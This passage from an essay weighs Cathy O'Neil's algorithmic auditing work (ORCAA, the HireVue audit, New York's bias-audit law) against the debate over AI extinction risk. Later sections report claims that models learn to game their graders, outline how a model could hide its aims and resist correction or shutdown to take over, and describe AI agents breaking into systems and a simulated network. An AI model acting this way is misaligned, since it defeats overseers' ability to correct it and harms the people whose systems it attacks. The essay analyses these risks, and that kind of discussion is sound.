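Clay Shirky, reviewing the book for the New York Times, thought its solutions were weaker than its account of the problem. O'Neil's practical answer was to start a company, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), in October 2016. She expected employers to pay for help once they realised that a hiring algorithm might break discrimination law, but she told SuperDataScience that not many did.

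She modelled the work on a case she had taken for the attorney general of Illinois while writing the book. A payday lender was making borrowers buy insurance with their loans. By her account, this pushed the effective annual interest rate above 500 per cent, in a state with a limit of about 36 per cent. Because she had all the company's data, she could show that the insurance was never used, and the lender settled and repaid customers. She was bothered that the measure she had built for the judge then disappeared. She wanted regulators to make every lender publish it each quarter.

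As O'Neil describes the process in her Senate statement, ORCAA's auditors start by asking "For whom could this fail?" They examine one use of the system, because the same code can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. They ask each affected group what failure would look like to them, and enter the answers in a grid called the Ethical Matrix. Then they measure the concerns and decide which are urgent. The worst are tracked on dials in what O'Neil calls a cockpit, each with a redline marking the point at which the operator should act.

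O'Neil wants many measures because a single number is easy to game. In finance, she had worked on value at risk, which estimates the loss a bank should not exceed on, say, 95 per cent of days. Traders could make the estimate look good by pushing their risk into the other 5 per cent.

Someone still has to choose the cockpit's redlines. In her statement, O'Neil complains that discussions of fairness get stuck on dozens of competing metrics, and she recommends plain sentences instead. Her hypothetical example is a student lender whose average interest rates differ by less than one percentage point between races "after accounting for borrowers' FICO scores". Anyone can understand that sentence and see that it adjusts for FICO, the standard American credit score. But people must still decide whether the adjustment is fair, and a critic would contest it because credit scores partly reflect family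 wealth.

Simple arithmetic supports O'Neil's point that bias is easier to prove for a group than for one applicant. If 1,000 women and 1,000 equally qualified men applied for jobs through a biased system that passed 30 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women, about 100 women would lose an interview because of bias. But 800 women would be rejected, so the chance that bias explains any particular woman's rejection is only one in eight, far below the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts usually apply. An analyst could still estimate what the company owes the women as a group.

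### The HireVue audit

ORCAA's most public audit was for HireVue, a company whose software scores recorded job interviews. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) recounts that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 that HireVue's use of AI was unfair and deceptive. ORCAA examined the ready-made tests that HireVue sold for hiring graduates. These combined video answers and games into eight scores, for qualities such as adaptability and willingness to learn. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

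ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) concluded that the tests "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The tests met the four-fifths rule, a rough legal standard under which each group's pass rate should be at least 80 per cent of the best-performing group's. The audit also found a problem with how HireVue's software set aside about 5 per cent of videos for a human to score. It set aside minority candidates' videos more often than others, largely because those candidates gave more very short answers. HireVue then let the algorithm score those answers, which closed the gap in how often humans stepped in but did not necessarily improve the candidates' scores.

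The report states its limits. It covers one use, which ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick because it was challenging, and which was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. ORCAA took HireVue's word that it had made the promised fixes. ORCAA also checked whether the algorithm predicted the scores that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, not whether high scorers did the job well. O'Neil's book criticizes personality tests for predicting job performance poorly.

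HireVue's press release (2021) quoted the favourable sentence and called the audited product "a representative use case", more or less the opposite of what ORCAA had written. News the same day that HireVue was dropping facial analysis made the audit look more consequential than it was, since the phase-out had begun earlier, according to ORCAA's report. In a Fast Company article, reposted by Low (2021) as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, Alex Engler complained that the audit "supposedly exonerated" the algorithms. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) asked whether such audits reduce bias or are "simply good PR". ORCAA's report was more careful than its critics might suppose, but HireVue controlled how it was publicised.

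In 2026 O'Neil told SuperDataScience that some of her competitors "will just literally write whatever you want to hear for a fee", and that the fee is low because the work is easy. She had seen the same thing in finance, where agencies gave top ratings to bad mortgage bonds. She proposes making auditors publish their methods and code, even when the results stay private. That would expose weak tests, but it would not have stopped HireVue from misdescribing, in a press release, a report that anyone could download.

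O'Neil lost most of her private clients after the 2024 election, when companies stopped fearing federal enforcement. She has since founded a nonprofit, OCEAN, to do the statistics for people suing technology companies. She turned down TikTok for the third time when it asked for her help against claims that it harmed young women. OCEAN has worked with a lawyer for parents whose children killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and O'Neil gave a deposition in a case against an education company accused of scoring pupils without their parents' permission. Working for plaintiffs removes the conflict of interest in auditing a paying client, although an expert for the plaintiffs also has a side. O'Neil says foundations are hard to persuade.

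### Audits and risk in law

New York City required bias audits by law before most places did. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, sells these audits, but that isn't evidence that she shaped the law.

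The law effectively chose one of the competing measures of fairness. Auditors compare selection rates by sex, by race and by the two combined, without considering who was qualified. Chouldechova thought equal selection rates were a poor standard for predicting crime but a suitable one for employment. The law sets no pass mark, though. It also leaves out age and disability, so the audit would not have tested the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday* or helped Kyle Behm.

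Compliance with the law looks poor. In a 2024 study, *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

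The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers several of the uses of algorithms that O'Neil discusses. It classes systems as high-risk if they screen job applicants, score credit, assess students or help the police judge who may offend. Providers must manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. People can demand an explanation of some decisions, which addresses O'Neil's concern about opacity. The overlap doesn't prove that the book influenced the act, which borrows its structure from the EU's older rules on product safety. For most of these uses, providers certify their own systems without an outside auditor. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

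The act also has a gap, because its definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules people have written. A questionnaire with fixed points for each answer could fall outside the definition, even though O'Neil considers some scores of that kind the most frightening of all.

She raised the same doubt about the newest American laws. In July 2026 she told SuperDataScience that Illinois had passed a law that week requiring audits, "maybe" only of AI systems, that Connecticut had recently passed one too, and that such laws would take effect in 2027. She was pleased, but she didn't say what the audits must cover or who may perform them, and New York's experience suggests that whether a law changes anything depends on those details. She was directly involved in Massachusetts, where she had urged people drafting an audit law to make its language strong, though the bill had yet to be written.

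### Judging algorithms by what they do

Ben Green, who teaches information and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks the problem starts with what data scientists choose to measure. They usually judge an algorithm by its mathematical properties, a habit he calls algorithmic formalism. In *Algorithmic Realism* (2026), he argues that they should judge it above all by what happens when people use it.

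He told Hendrix (2026), in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, that he learned the difference in Memphis. As a new graduate, he helped build a model to show the city which run-down properties needed investment. The city had no money to repair or demolish the properties the model identified, and no staff to maintain the website, which soon stopped working. He later studied tools that met the standards for accuracy and fairness but failed because the people using them misread the results or didn't want the tools.

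By this standard, the HireVue audit and New York's selection rates both stop too early, because neither shows who got hired and how they did. Green's test also counts against some of O'Neil's cases. She inferred much of the damage from how a model was built, and when economists measured what happened after credit bureaus deleted old bankruptcies, they found no effect on employment. But effects show up only once a system is in use, when it may already have hurt people. O'Neil's proposal to run the human and automated processes side by side would catch some of that harm early, but only if the institution tracks the people both processes reject.

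## The dispute over present harms and existential risk

O'Neil wrote about people who had already lost a job, a loan or their freedom, whereas in the spring of 2023 AI researchers and executives asked governments to act on a harm that had not yet happened. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Extinction is the main example of an existential risk, a term that also covers any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

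The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors objected within days. They liked some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for machine-made media, but thought that fear of imaginary "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these proposals. They wanted regulators to deal with exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media that reproduces prejudice, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wrote that people and corporations cause these harms by choosing to deploy the systems.

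By March 2026 the public had mostly stopped talking about extinction, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). The subject came back in September, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he did not say what anyone should do about it. Several Anthropic researchers issued similar warnings the same week (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). Critics replied much as they had in 2023. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption ignores data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

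### The distraction argument

The distraction argument combines four claims: AI already causes documented harm; attention and money are limited; talk of extinction diverts both from present harms; and this benefits AI companies. The case of the Houston teachers who could not check their scores is enough to show that present harms exist, even though O'Neil overstated some others.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the fullest account of limited attention in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that people take cues from one another about what to worry about. Societies spend little on deflecting asteroids, for example, because other problems are more pressing. Richards and colleagues conclude that making extinction a global priority must divert resources from privacy, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers.

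Attention to existential risk need not come at the expense of present harms. It might come from subjects unrelated to AI, or people who start worrying about one danger of AI might become more interested in the rest. Richards and colleagues themselves acknowledge that talk of a rogue superintelligence could make policymakers notice AI safety. They are more convincing when they argue that policies can conflict, a problem that more attention would not remove. For example, a ban on releasing models openly might keep a dangerous AI from spreading, but it could also make AI systems less transparent and protect monopolies.

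Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, present the signatories of the extinction statement with a dilemma. If they believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should have shut down their data centres. If they thought the danger would arise only after another scientific breakthrough, harms already under way were more urgent. But a distant danger can still be urgent if the precautions take years, as with climate change. The dilemma is also harder for critics to rely on now that some researchers expect the danger within a few years.

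Lazar and colleagues also noticed that the industry leaders who signed were asking for rules that would strengthen their own position. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed on everyone else. But a company can profit from a true belief, and Coxon was no longer paid by the industry when he gave his warning. The companies' interests are a good reason to examine the rules they propose, but weak evidence about the size of the risk.

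Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, makes a moral objection that holds whether or not talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. In an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she said that low-wage workers, black people, women and disabled people already live with threats from these systems. She argued that waiting for a danger that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that the earlier threats did not count. This is a strong objection to waiting, but it doesn't show that the risk of extinction is small, and extinction would also kill the people she is defending.

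### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the argument in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of harm today, or as a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

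The experiments are good evidence about public opinion, though reading a few headlines is different from following months of news coverage. Survey respondents can also say they are very worried about everything, whereas a committee with time for three hearings has to choose among issues, and the experiments can't show which ones it would drop.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of talk about extinction, still covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Britain's AI Safety Summit that November better fits the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk. The organisers said existing national and international processes were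 a better place to deal with bias and misinformation.

Funders also kept supporting the critics. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Its grants to Gebru's research institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Google searches for the best-known critics and for algorithmic bias mostly held steady or rose after the open letters. But ChatGPT increased interest in AI generally in 2023, and nobody knows how much funding and attention the critics would have received without the letters.

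Senator Bernie Sanders is the best example of a lawmaker whose emphasis has moved from present harms to existential risk. In May 2026 a guest and a host on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 were baffled that he had spent most of an event on extinction and mentioned labour and data centres only in passing. In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to *AI 185 preference cascade*. To show that this change reduced his work on present harms, a critic would have to find a labour bill or a hearing that he gave up because of it.

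The quiet period before September 2026 is also a problem for the distraction argument. If talk of extinction had been holding back action on present harms, that action should have increased once the talk faded. Instead, O'Neil lost most of her corporate clients as their fear of federal enforcement receded. This evidence is weak because a change of government could easily have hidden any benefit, but it does suggest that who holds power matters more than what people worry about.

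### O'Neil on advanced AI

O'Neil's own view differs somewhat from the distraction argument. In a 2017 essay for the Boston Review, excerpted in e-flux's *Know Thy Futurist*, she sorted futurists by how worried they were and whether they believed in a singularity, a point at which accelerating technology transforms human existence. She noted that the optimists tended to be rich white men. She added that for the average person there was "no difference" between the singularity these people imagined and a world in which automated decisions already put that person at a disadvantage.

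Slate Star Codex's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017) replied that the average person would notice a singularity that went badly, because it would kill her. The post also accused O'Neil of judging futurists by their race and sex rather than their arguments. It compared her division to one between climatologists who study hurricanes and those who study flooded cities, when most people who care about one also care about the other. O'Neil's sentence is indefensible if she meant it literally. She may have meant only that people who already lose out have little reason to be excited about the future, but that has no bearing on whether the future is dangerous.

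In July 2026 SuperDataScience asked O'Neil whether AI would soon do all the work that a person can do remotely. She said this was far beyond what she found plausible. She argued that nobody would choose a restaurant because of a glowing review by an AI, which has never tasted anything. She expected AI to take over some digital work and degrade much of the rest, as factory owners once degraded metalwork by studying skilled metalworkers, writing down what they knew, and replacing them with people who fed sheets into a machine.

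In late 2026, AI still doesn't do all digital work, but the restaurant review is a poor test because most remote work doesn't involve tasting food. Infobae reported in October, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed its work. Anthropic published an estimate in September that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. O'Neil could say that engineers who now check a machine's code have been degraded in the way she described. Her doubts about AI's abilities look much weaker than her concerns about its effects on workers.

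Two months later, in *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity*, O'Neil (2026) says she doesn't believe the scenarios in which AI causes human extinction, because they begin with people handing over their finances, power grids and weapons to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. She thinks people won't do that, since the agents make stupid mistakes, break into things and have already lost the public's trust. She predicts that criminals will use large numbers of agents to empty so many bank accounts that banks will disconnect from the internet within two years, and people will go back to queuing for cash, as in the 1980s. She comes closest to the distraction argument when she complains that AI safety researchers talk about extinction without admitting that they have built a tool that could take down the internet.

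O'Neil's prediction undermines her reassurance, because an agent that can break into a bank doesn't need to be given control of it. Distrust also may not stop people from giving agents more control. Two days after the essay, she linked to a story about Mastercard joining Visa in letting AI bots shop for their customers, and worried that this was exactly the wrong direction. In the same post she proposed prosecuting individuals for large-scale harm through AI, but admitted that international gangs would be hard to catch. She later linked to a Wall Street Journal story under the headline *Oh look, banks are being hacked by AI* (2026).

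O'Neil's best answer is to keep important systems offline. She notes that American voting machines are secure partly because they are offline, and she hopes the same is true of weapons. If governments disconnected all the systems that mattered, and did so in time, many of the scenarios she rejects would become much harder to carry out.

### The case for worrying about extinction

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. Developers train a model by scoring its behaviour and reinforcing whatever scores well. They want the model to help people, but they can only reward what a grader sees. Behaviour that fools the grader also scores well, so training can reinforce it. Christiano worries that models are already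 learning to game the grading.

Christiano's account is very close to O'Neil's complaint about proxies, though he doesn't make the comparison himself. Both involve exploiting the gap between a score and what people want, which teachers were suspected of doing in Washington and the model does in Christiano's account. O'Neil makes a similar observation in her September essay, where she says that agents keep breaking into things because somebody gave them a goal and they found that way to reach it.

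A model that games a test would have to do several more things to take over. It would have to keep pursuing high scores, or some other goal its designers did not intend, outside training. It would also have to work out that people could prevent this by correcting it or switching it off, hide what it was doing until it could stop them, and be capable enough to succeed. Unlike a teacher who changes test answers, an AI that is better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking might be capable enough.

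Richards and colleagues doubt the last step. An AI needs people to mine metals, build power stations and make chips, so it could not survive killing them until machines could run the whole economy. They expect robotics to advance slowly enough for people to notice and intervene at several points. This makes sudden extinction less likely. The argument is weaker against an AI that takes control and keeps people alive because it needs them, and humanity could still permanently lose its future that way. Intervention also depends on people acting on the warnings, and the companies have strong reasons to keep going.

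They also compare the argument for prioritising extinction with Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. But the argument also works with finite numbers. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) considers whether mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that would save 8.2 million lives on average, without counting anyone in the future. Gowers, a mathematician who had always worried more about climate change, took this as a reason to study the risk, not as proof that it is large. The argument's weak point is that nobody can measure the 0.1 per cent. If the true figure is a thousand times smaller, the estimate falls to 8,200 lives.

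### Where O'Neil's three tests fall short

O'Neil's tests of opacity, scale and damage all start with a person whom a model scores. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them some extra access. If criminals did the same to a hospital, patients could lose their records or treatment. The model would never have scored those patients, so they would have no hidden rating to ask to see and no unfair question to have removed.

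The tests also leave out capability. O'Neil's view is that an algorithm's complexity has nothing to do with how frightening it is. That holds for a prison questionnaire, but not for hacking. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never managed to take over the institute's network. Publishing how the newer models work, or naming an executive responsible for them, would not make them less able to break in.

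Her 2026 restatement is better because she now stresses accountability and choice. A bank's customers cannot opt out of a world in which criminals have these tools, and they have good reason to ask who was supposed to check the tools before release. But to answer that question, a regulator needs to measure what a model can do, as the institute did, as well as whom it treats unfairly, because an audit that compared the hit rates for men and women would miss the problem.

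### Attempts to join the two concerns

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that present harms could lead to an existential catastrophe. She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one. In the second, manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption wear down institutions until a shock that a healthy society could have survived causes an irreversible collapse. O'Neil's offline banks could be an early stage of an accumulative catastrophe, although O'Neil thinks people might end up happier without the internet.

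If Kasirzadeh is right, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk. But almost any harm can be the first step toward catastrophe if the chain of events is long enough. Societies have survived much discrimination and fraud, so somebody needs to say which harms weaken institutions, by how much, and whether the damage lasts. Otherwise the theory cannot help a regulator choose between a biased credit score and a chatbot that spreads lies before an election.

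AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Berlin, partly agrees. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously and describe a similar chain, from human rights violations through weakened democracy to a society too divided to deal with existential threats. They also make the distraction argument, directing it at longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. On this view, if a trillion people might live in the future, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point counts as saving ten billion lives, more than everyone now alive. They argue that no violation of one person's rights can outweigh such a number, so the two perspectives remain "structurally at odds".

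That is a fair criticism of anyone who reasons this way, but it doesn't apply to everyone who worries about extinction. Gowers counted only people alive today, and Christiano was talking about the next three years. People can also refuse to trade away rights and still want to prevent a disaster. Loi and colleagues have a stronger case when they object to precise probabilities based on polls of experts. They add that AI companies find existential risk convenient because it doesn't threaten their business. That was plausible when the companies were paying for safety research, but it is hard to argue that a bill to ban superintelligence wouldn't threaten their business.

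Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* uses the companies' warnings against them and questions why private companies should have so much power over the future, whether or not AI causes extinction. The consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits took the same approach on 12 November 2026, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them developing more advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' statements that AI could threaten humanity.

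Public Citizen still works on present harms. J. B. Branch, one of its policy directors, went on O'Neil's podcast to discuss how schools buy AI tools. The choice of law also connects the two concerns, since unfair-practice law normally protects customers from companies that cheat them, much like the payday lender O'Neil investigated in Illinois. However, that law may be a poor fit for extinction risk. Under California's main unfair competition law, private plaintiffs usually have to show that they have already lost money or property, so a case about extinction could depend on proving a present harm.
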